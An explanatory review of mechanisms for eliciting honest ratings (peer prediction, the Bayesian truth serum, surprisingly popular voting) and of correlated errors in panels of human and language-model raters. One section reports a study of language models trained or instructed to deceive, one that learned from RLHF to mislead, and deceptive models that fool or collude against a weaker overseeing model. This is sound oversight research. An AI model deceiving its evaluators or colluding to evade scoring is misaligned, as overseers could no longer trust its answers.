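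Ada's total is therefore 2, 0 or −2. The idea is that if A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose A scores one point higher than B in the Bradley–Terry model and C scores halfway between them. C then beats B 62% of the time and A 38% of the time, so Ada earns 0.49 on average by choosing A and loses 0.49 by choosing B. If C instead scores three points higher than A, it beats both almost every time, and Ada earns only 0.06 on average by choosing A.

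The developer doesn't need to know the outputs' scores or the raters' accuracy. The proof assumes that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. Each rater judges only one pair, but the developer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons to make sure the right third outputs are available.

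Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. An equilibrium in which raters use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues argue that reaching it would take complicated coordination.

The proof also assumes that raters have similar tastes. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the latest technology while others want a low price and ease of use. A buyer from one group may earn more by misreporting if their payment depends on two people from the other group. On politically contested questions, this payment could therefore penalise raters who honestly report a minority view.

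The researchers tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women, a group they chose to limit disagreements that would violate their assumptions. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people 100 times and averaged the payments. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. A woman who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less.

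The other test used a version for social networks, which pays people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend. It used data on whether 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga. With real answers, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount and the average payment was 0.37, compared with half of users and an average close to zero with random answers.

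These tests show that real opinions have roughly the structure the payment needs. The researchers calculated the payments from existing data, so the tests don't show how people would respond to them.

The four designs differ in what they require and what they promise:

| Design | What the developer must know | What "truthful" means |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a colleague's report (2005) | How common each answer is and how accurate raters are | Honesty is best if everyone else is honest |
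| Agreement minus chance agreement (2013) | That raters who try beat a coin toss and neither answer is too rare | Also, no other equilibrium pays more |
| Correlated agreement (2016) | Which pairs of answers are positively correlated | No strategies pay more, and ignoring the items pays less |
| Bonus and penalty for comparisons (2024) | That preferences are transitive and raters have similar tastes | Honesty is best if everyone else is honest, and no equilibrium with a shared strategy pays more |

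### What people did when the payments were real

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Groups of people played the game repeatedly in real time and learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing about what they had seen. Some other experiments found honest reporting, including one in which players had many possible answers, which probably made it harder to settle on the same uninformative one.

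Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging honest reports and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work on real people. Most are too complicated to explain to participants, so it is hard to test whether the incentives work as the theory predicts. A badly chosen payment could also do harm. Shnayder and colleagues raise the concern that people who would otherwise be honest might start to misreport once their pay depends on matching others.

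Even if everyone is honest, the payments are a noisy measure of how good each rater is. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes) studies this variability in simulations based on three million student assessments, because it affects fairness and how quickly participants learn. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) argues that developers should test whether these methods reward raters fairly, as well as whether they resist manipulation.

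In the example, suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and each judges 100 items and is compared with raters who are right 80% of the time. Their expected totals are 18 and 12, but chance moves each total by about 7, so the worse rater comes out ahead roughly a quarter of the time. A developer using these totals as voting weights would need far more than 100 items per rater.

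### Cheap cues that everyone can see

Raters who judged by length earned 0.50 in the example because length varies from item to item and both raters see the same length. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove this reward, because it only removes the reward for habits that ignore the item. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this problem is general. Earlier proofs had assumed that each rater learns only one thing about an item, but a student marking an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance and has to read it to judge its reasoning.

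Their argument covers any payment that depends only on the reports and doesn't require the developer to know the raters' statistics in advance. Suppose judging carefully and judging by length produce the same pattern of agreement. Both then earn the same payment, but judging by length takes no effort, so the raters are all better off if they all judge by length. Such situations exist for every payment of this kind.

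The payment for comparisons has the same weakness. If everyone chooses the longer output, their choices fit a single ordering perfectly. Ada earns 2 when C's length falls between A's and B's, which happens one time in three, and nothing otherwise, so she averages 0.67. Honest raters who are right on 80% of pairs average only 0.24.

Delegation can also act as a shared cue. If Ada and Ben both copy Dan, and Dan chooses each answer half the time, they earn 0.50 under the rule that subtracts chance agreement. A developer who combined delegation with peer prediction would have to compare only raters who had judged the item themselves.

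Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having trusted evaluators check a random sample of items. Raters earn money for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on those items and a flat fee on the rest. This makes honest effort each rater's best choice, whatever the others do. They also proved that adding any of the peer prediction methods they examined for the unchecked items increases the number of checks needed.

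Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, length is unrelated to quality, and careful judgment costs a rater 0.03 in the same units as the payments. On a checked item, careful work earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and judging by length earns nothing. With a flat fee for unchecked items, the developer has to check just over 10% of items to make careful work worthwhile, since 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. If unchecked items use peer prediction, judging by length earns 0.50 on each of them and careful work earns 0.18. The developer would then have to check more than 56% of items before everyone would be better off working carefully.

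### How much the objection matters

Dasgupta and Ghosh had already considered random checks and rejected them as too wasteful at the scale needed for good incentives. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown disagree, partly because they assume that the developer doesn't care how large the rewards are. That is reasonable for course grades or points, but with cash, the rarer the checks, the more money has to depend on each one. To make 9 cents of effort worthwhile while checking only 1% of items, the developer would have to put about $30 at stake on each checked item.

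Shnayder and colleagues replied that a cue is a threat only if it pays better than honest judgment, which earns 0.18 in the two-answer example. A cue that applies to only 5% of items, such as swearing, earns 0.095, and a cue that raters interpret the same way only 55% of the time earns 0.05. They also cite simulations of how populations learn, in which honesty was significantly more stable under payments that make it the most profitable strategy.

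The reply is correct, but it should do little to reassure developers who collect comparisons. With two answers, no strategy can earn more than 0.50, and honest raters earn that much only if they never disagree. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, so they would earn about 0.21 if each answer were equally common. Raters who judged by length would earn close to 0.50, because everyone can see length and it usually differs between outputs.

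A rater whose colleagues are all honest can also be tempted to follow a cue that correlates with their judgments. Suppose Ben, judging honestly, prefers the longer output 65% of the time. Ada scores 0.15 by always choosing the longer one and 0.18 by judging carefully. The multiplier must then be more than $3, rather than 50 cents, to make 9 cents of effort worthwhile.

Developers can remove some cues. If the program shuffles the outputs separately for each rater, choosing the first one earns nothing. Pairing outputs of similar length would make length less useful, but raters could still judge by formatting or a confident tone.

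### Scoring language models with a weaker model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. The usual way to automate scoring is to ask another model to judge each answer, but a strong model may be able to fool a weak judge. In their method, the weak model only predicts text. It estimates how probable one model's answer is, reads a second model's answer to the same question, and estimates the probability again. The second model's score is

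ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer makes the first answer four times as probable, the second model scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The program repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results. In theory, an honest, informative answer helps predict the other models' answers, while a misleading or empty one doesn't. If all the models share the same expectations about one another's answers, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

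Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and typical responses were 300 to 1,000 words long.

For the training test, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring one. A model with only 135 million parameters produced the scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct judgments of either that small model or one with 7 billion parameters.

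Peer prediction also detected deception when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the model evaluating them. When a model judged the others directly, it did worse than random guessing at identifying the honest ones if the deceptive ones were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain that misleading text harms a weak model's predictions more, because a weak model has to rely on what it has just read, while a capable one can work out the likely answer without help.

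The same logic means that the method gets worse when the predictor is strong. In another test, the researchers measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The models that gave the answers had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the scoring model | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
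| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for good scores, so the differences between the columns matter more than the size of the numbers. Direct judging by the largest model did best overall, so peer prediction is most useful when no capable enough judge is available.

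The benefit of a weak predictor wasn't consistent either. The honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from a predictor nearly five times the size of the models it scored, and the worst from one less than half their size.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method thus worked best on structured reasoning, where developers can often check answers automatically, and worst on some subjects where they are more likely to need human raters.

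The method was also less reliable when several models were deceptive. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest models scored higher when only one model was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems don't cover collusion, which Qiu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

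Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. One had instead learned from ordinary RLHF to mislead people, and the pattern was similar. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. The experiments also didn't include human raters, or honest models that shared a false belief. The answers of models like that would help predict one another, so a shared mistake could score as well as the truth.

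## The surprisingly popular answer

Asking raters one extra question about each item can sometimes expose a mistake that most of them share. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

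Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of raters say yes and the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no" even though nearly twice as many raters said yes.

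The predictions for "yes" are too high because people who think Philadelphia is the capital see little reason for anyone to disagree, while people who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others don't. In Prelec and colleagues' data, those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and those who said no expected to be in the minority.

### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

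The proof for two answers compares the real world, where 65% of people say Philadelphia is the capital, with an imaginary one where it is. In the imaginary world even more people would say so, perhaps 90%. Raters know how people would vote in each world but not which world they are in, so each prediction falls somewhere between 65% and 90%. The average prediction must therefore be higher than the actual 65%.

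To see where the 75% could come from, suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 44% chance that Philadelphia is the capital. Each rater then gets a private clue and votes for the answer that now seems more likely:

| | Clue points to yes | Clue points to no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 65% | 35% |
| Chance they give Philadelphia of being the capital | 52% | 18% |
| Share of yes votes they predict | 78% | 70% |

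We still need to show that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two vote shares equals the odds that the answer is correct after seeing one vote for it, divided by the odds before. People who vote for an answer think it more likely to be correct than people who don't, so a vote always raises the odds and the ratio is above 1. In the example, a "no" vote raises the odds of "no" from about 1.3 to about 4.5. "No" therefore gets 3.5 times as many votes when it is correct (35%) as when it is wrong (10%).

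The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, and not everyone votes for the correct one.
- The crowd is large enough for chance to have no effect on the vote shares.
- Given the correct answer, people's clues are independent and equally reliable.
- Everyone has the same starting belief, knows how common each clue would be in each world, and reasons by Bayes' rule.
- Everyone reports their vote and prediction honestly.

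Few people reason this carefully, but some errors don't change the result. If raters predict the vote only for the world they think is more likely, the average prediction rises to 81% and "no" still wins. Raters who find the prediction too hard may say 50%, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the example, "no" stops winning once more than 40% of raters do this.

The method can also help a small panel. With three raters from this crowd, the method picks "no" unless all three say yes, so it is right about 73% of the time whichever answer is correct. A majority vote would be right 97% of the time if the answer were yes, but only 28% if it were no.

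### Why confidence is not enough

A developer could instead ask raters how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. Prelec and colleagues proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with ideal raters. They constructed models of two questions, the one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

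| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so only the predictions can distinguish the two questions. In the Columbia model, raters start out doubting that the city is the capital and expect few people to say yes, which makes a 67% yes vote surprisingly high.

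### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Prelec had already used the same pair of questions to calculate a payment, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part depends on how surprisingly popular the rater's answer is:

ln(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes).

In the Philadelphia example, a "no" earns ln(0.35 / 0.25), or about 0.34, and a "yes" earns ln(0.65 / 0.75), or about −0.14. Raters can't know these amounts in advance, but voting honestly is still their best choice if the others do the same. A rater whose clue points to "no" expects to earn about 0.1 by voting "no" and to lose about 0.1 by voting "yes". A rater whose clue points to "yes" expects to break even by voting "yes" and to lose about 0.3 by voting "no". Raters take their own clue as a sign that such clues are common, so they expect their own answer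 to do better than the group predicts.

The serum gives people a reason to be honest, whereas the 2017 method is meant to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest combining them on controversial topics, because predictions give people a new way to manipulate the result. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that nobody will say yes. In the example, only 14% of raters would need to do this to change the result. Paying for accurate predictions means that these raters would lose money, though a rater who cares enough about the outcome may accept the loss.

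### Finding experts without a track record

When a question has more than two answers, several of them can beat their predictions. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer k a score that also takes account of who made which prediction:

V(k) = (share who vote k) × Σᵢ (share of i votes predicted by k voters) / (share of k votes predicted by i voters).

The sum runs over all the answers, including k itself, which contributes 1. In the Philadelphia example, "no" voters predict that 70% will say yes, and "yes" voters predict that 22% will say no. The scores are

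V(no) = 0.35 × (1 + 0.70 / 0.22) ≈ 1.46

V(yes) = 0.65 × (1 + 0.22 / 0.70) ≈ 0.85.

The first score is about 1.7 times the second, which is also the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to the correct answer, 82% and 48%. The program has thus identified the better-informed group without an answer key or any record of past performance.

The best-informed group can still vote for the wrong answer. Suppose A is correct, and some raters give A a 45% chance and B 55%, while others give A 40%, B 30% and C 30%. The first group gives A a higher probability than the second does, but it votes for B, so the method may choose B. To rule this out, the proof assumes that the people who vote for an answer always give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

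Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) proposed using people's predictions about others to identify experts whose past performance is unknown. Palley and Satopää (2023) proposed using such predictions to weight people's estimates in an average.

These methods are an alternative to nomination, because both rely on what raters know about one another. Nominating someone requires knowing who judges well, while making a prediction requires only a sense of what most people will think, which a rater can have even among strangers. The extra influence also lasts for only one question, so nobody accumulates votes that an attacker could rent. But raters have to answer two questions about every item, whereas delegation saves them work.

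The method works best when an informed minority also knows that the majority is mistaken. Suppose 30% of raters are pharmacists who know the right dose of a medicine, and the other 70% share a misconception and expect 90% of people to agree with them. If the pharmacists expect only 20% of people to give the right answer, that answer wins because its 30% of the votes exceeds the average prediction of 13%. If the pharmacists instead expect 90% of people to know the right dose, the average prediction rises to 34% and the wrong answer wins. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec similarly describes crowds in which some evidence is common knowledge and some is known only to small groups.

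For AI feedback, the method is promising when an answer includes a convincing but invented citation. The few raters who look it up will know that it is fake and that most others won't have checked. The case for using the method in disputes over values is weaker, because an unexpectedly common view there isn't any more likely to be right.

### The first experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items:

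| Question | Participants | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this state's largest city its capital? | Three groups at MIT and Princeton, 116 people in all | 50 for each group |
| Is this trivia statement true? | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students | 90 for each group |

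Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Errors fell most for state capitals, by 48%, but by only 14% for trivia. The method rarely overturns a majority when the average prediction is close to an even split. The online workers' average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies.

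The artworks show how a majority vote can magnify a shared bias. People know that expensive art is rare, so they guess low when they don't recognise a work. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals was correct only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

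In pilot tests, the majority had been wrong on about half of the trivia questions the researchers chose, and asking whether a state's largest city is its capital tempts people to say yes even when it isn't. If majorities are usually right about AI outputs, the method will have fewer errors to fix and more chances to overturn correct answers.

### Forecasts of games and elections

*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) tested the method on questions that nobody could yet answer. Each week of an American football season, the researchers asked 100 online workers to predict the winners of the coming games. They used only the predictions of those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 people a week.

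The paper originally reported that the method got 174 of 256 games right, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people, counting a tie as half. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrected a coding error and reduced the method's figure to 170, slightly below majority vote. The method did much worse with all 100 workers included.

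A small surprise can decide the result. In one game, participants predicted on average that 20% of people would pick the Cleveland Browns, and 22% did, so the method chose the Browns over a team with 78% of the votes, and the Browns lost. No week had more than 33 self-described experts, so one person's vote made a bigger difference than the gap of two percentage points. A developer could require a larger gap before overturning a majority, though Lee and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

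Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests and published their plans in advance. They also used quizzes to measure participants' knowledge:

| Forecasts and participants | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
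| The same games, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| The same races, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The method performed best whenever the participants had demonstrated knowledge, but it beat majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The method clearly did badly with people who only claimed to be experts. A developer who wants to restrict it to knowledgeable raters would therefore need to test them on questions with known answers.

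The method may work poorly for forecasts because they often lack an informed minority, like the people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Someone who expects an upset has only a hunch. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method finds the best answer given the available evidence. For forecasts, they recommend asking which outcome the current evidence makes more likely.

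### From single answers to rankings

A developer may want raters to rank several AI outputs, but four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could predict how common each ranking will be. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) ask people to predict much less in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, first released in 2021. In the most detailed version of their method, each person ranks the items and then predicts which ranking will be most common.

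A program breaks the rankings into pairs and converts each predicted order into a rough percentage. Suppose 40% of people rank A above B, and everyone expects most people to rank B above A. The program might record that people who favour A predict 35% support for A, and people who favour B predict 40%. The average prediction across everyone is then 38%. Because A's actual support of 40% is higher than that, the program ranks A above B.

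Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 720 online workers and 60 questions, each about four countries' populations, four films' earnings or four paintings' prices. People's votes for the top item and their predictions of others' votes were each wrong about 75% of the time, no better than random guessing. Combining the two gave a significantly lower error rate. When people gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the method found the top item more often than six standard voting rules that ignored the predictions, even though those rules used three times as many responses. More detailed predictions generally improved the results but took people longer. The researchers used 15 questions with known answers to choose the percentages, so a developer would need a small set of such questions.

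### Panels of language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the method to panels of language models. They calculated how often each pair of models gave the same answer across a whole dataset and used these rates as each model's predictions about the others, instead of asking the models for predictions.

In theory, this version does no better than majority vote. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time on two-answer questions, with independent errors. Any two agree 68% of the time, so a model that answers A predicts 68% for A, and one that answers B predicts 32%. If three answer A, the average prediction for A is 59%, and A wins because its actual share of the votes, 75%, is higher. The majority answer wins the same way whatever the size of the majority.

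When models differ in accuracy, the method can do worse than a majority vote. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, two models are always right and two answer by coin toss. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers choose the wrong answer and the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's answer can be predicted from the other's. The correct answer gets only 2 votes, fewer than the 2.33 predicted, so the method chooses the wrong one. Overall, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

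Ai and colleagues propose a remedy, inverse surprising popularity, which uses the prediction each model would have made if it had given a different answer. In the tied case, this lowers the expected number of votes for the correct answer to 1.67, so the rule picks that answer every time. They also simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on two-answer questions. The surprisingly popular method was right 79.9% of the time, majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%.

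Another of their rules gives each model the weight ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)), where x is its accuracy and K is the number of possible answers. With two answers, this is the log-odds rule. The program estimates the accuracies without an answer key by finding the values that best fit how often the models agree.

The researchers tested these rules on three datasets. UltraFeedback contains comparisons of AI responses, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and the third, from the Indian charity ARMMAN, records whether mothers listened to automated health calls. The first five rows below give the accuracy of a panel of four relatively strong models:

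| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
| Panels, out of 16, on which surprisingly popular beat majority vote | 15 | 0 | 4 |

The last row covers every panel made by picking one of two models from each of four families. The original method did better on UltraFeedback than the theory predicts, beating majority vote by an average of 1.5 percentage points. UltraFeedback is the dataset closest to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Part of the gain may come from ties, which are common when four models choose between two answers. Majority vote breaks these ties at random.

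The newer rules were more consistent. Across the three datasets, the inverse rule beat majority vote in 46 of 48 cases, and the estimated weights did so in 47. For the strong panel, the gains were about 0.5 to 1.5 points. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the gains could differ with current ones.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original method fails because language models have fewer of the systematic biases it corrects in people. The way they obtained the predictions may matter just as much. A model's agreement rates are the same for every question in a dataset, so they can't reflect a prediction that the others will get a particular question wrong. The Philadelphia example depends on that kind of prediction. A fairer test would have each model predict how the others will answer each question.

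The new rules also corrected few of the errors that the models shared. On 13,886 MMLU questions, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17% of these questions, the inverse rule on 19% and the estimated weights on 25%.

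## Shared errors and delegation among language models

Pooling judgments can't correct an item that every rater gets wrong, because majority vote, trust scores and delegation all choose among the answers that raters gave. Shared errors also do harm when some raters are right. In the earlier example of a 70%-accurate expert and four 60%-accurate raters, the four outvote the expert if they always make the same mistakes. Log-odds weights don't prevent this, because they count the four raters' shared opinion four times, giving it a combined weight of 1.62 compared with the expert's 0.85.

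Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a unanimous panel is right when errors are independent. If three independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If they always err together, it is wrong one time in ten, even though the votes look the same.

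### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent raters equivalent to a panel of correlated ones. Each rater scores 1 for a mistake on an item and 0 for a correct answer. Let v be the variance of this score across items, assumed to be the same for all n raters. Let r be the average correlation between two raters' scores, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

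The panel's error rate on an item is the average of the n scores. To find its variance, add v for each rater and rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of raters, then divide by n²:

variance = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m independent raters, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For nine raters with an r of 0.44, this is 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more raters of the same kind would hardly help, since m cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3 here.

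Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the number of votes a panel is worth describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority is right. In an earlier example, raters were right 80% of the time on four questions in five and 30% of the time on the fifth, which gives an r of 0.19. Suppose instead that raters are right 55% of the time on 64% of questions and 97% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still about 70%, r is still 0.19, and a very large panel is still worth about five votes. But shared difficulty makes the panel's majority likely to be wrong only on questions where raters are right less than half the time, so the majority is right on 80% of questions in the first case and on nearly all of them in the second.

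A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed each combination on its own.

### What panels of models achieve

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models four tests of 1,000 items each. The models came from seven families and were all released in 2024 or 2025. In three of the tests, they judged how short texts were related, for example whether one followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models judged which of two AI responses was better.

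| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

When all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

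Kohli tried estimating each model's reliability from the labels alone, and also weighting the models by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the models' errors were independent. A third method, which adjusted for the correlations between models' errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI.

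Known answers have been more useful for combining probabilities. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used 160 past forecasting questions to learn how to weight 15 models' forecasts. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

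Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, but models that scored below 60% also got equal votes. The average model scored about 75%, so majority vote would still be a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. They also note that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answers. That figure is very weak evidence for this, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

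### Better models, more similar mistakes

Replacing weak models with strong ones raises accuracy, but the errors that remain may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong:

| | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 349 models, 12,032 questions |
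|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. More importantly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shared errors also distort results when one model grades another. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so the graders in the study tended to overrate models weaker than themselves.

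Newer models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of ten raters built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.18 on the same pairs, so their votes were equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, although each rater was right only 63% of the time on average.

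Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's votes more independent but does not always make the panel more accurate. A panel of six strong models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong models from different companies scored 93.3% by themselves. On 300 comparisons about safety, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three strong models scored 68.0%.

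Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between accurate models' errors. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong and three models make independent errors. If each model agrees with the key 92% of the time, the measured correlation is about 0.43, because all three are usually marked wrong on the questions where the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small models, whose many real errors hide the effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concluded that a faulty key wasn't the main reason 15 small models made similar errors on estimation questions. Neither finding shows whether the same is true of models that are more than 90% accurate.

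### Shared errors among people

Kohli also compares the models with people. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. At that correlation, nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

This comparison favors people because the ground truth was the majority answer of the same annotators. If most of them had misread an item in the same way, their misreading would have counted as the correct answer, and models that disagreed would have been marked wrong.

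The difference between models and people is larger in forecasting, but less reliable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the people and the models were forecasting different events, and the choice of events affects the correlation, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

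People can also make very similar judgments when they have the same information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages sold from the same five facts. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, although some of that similarity would come from everyone being right.

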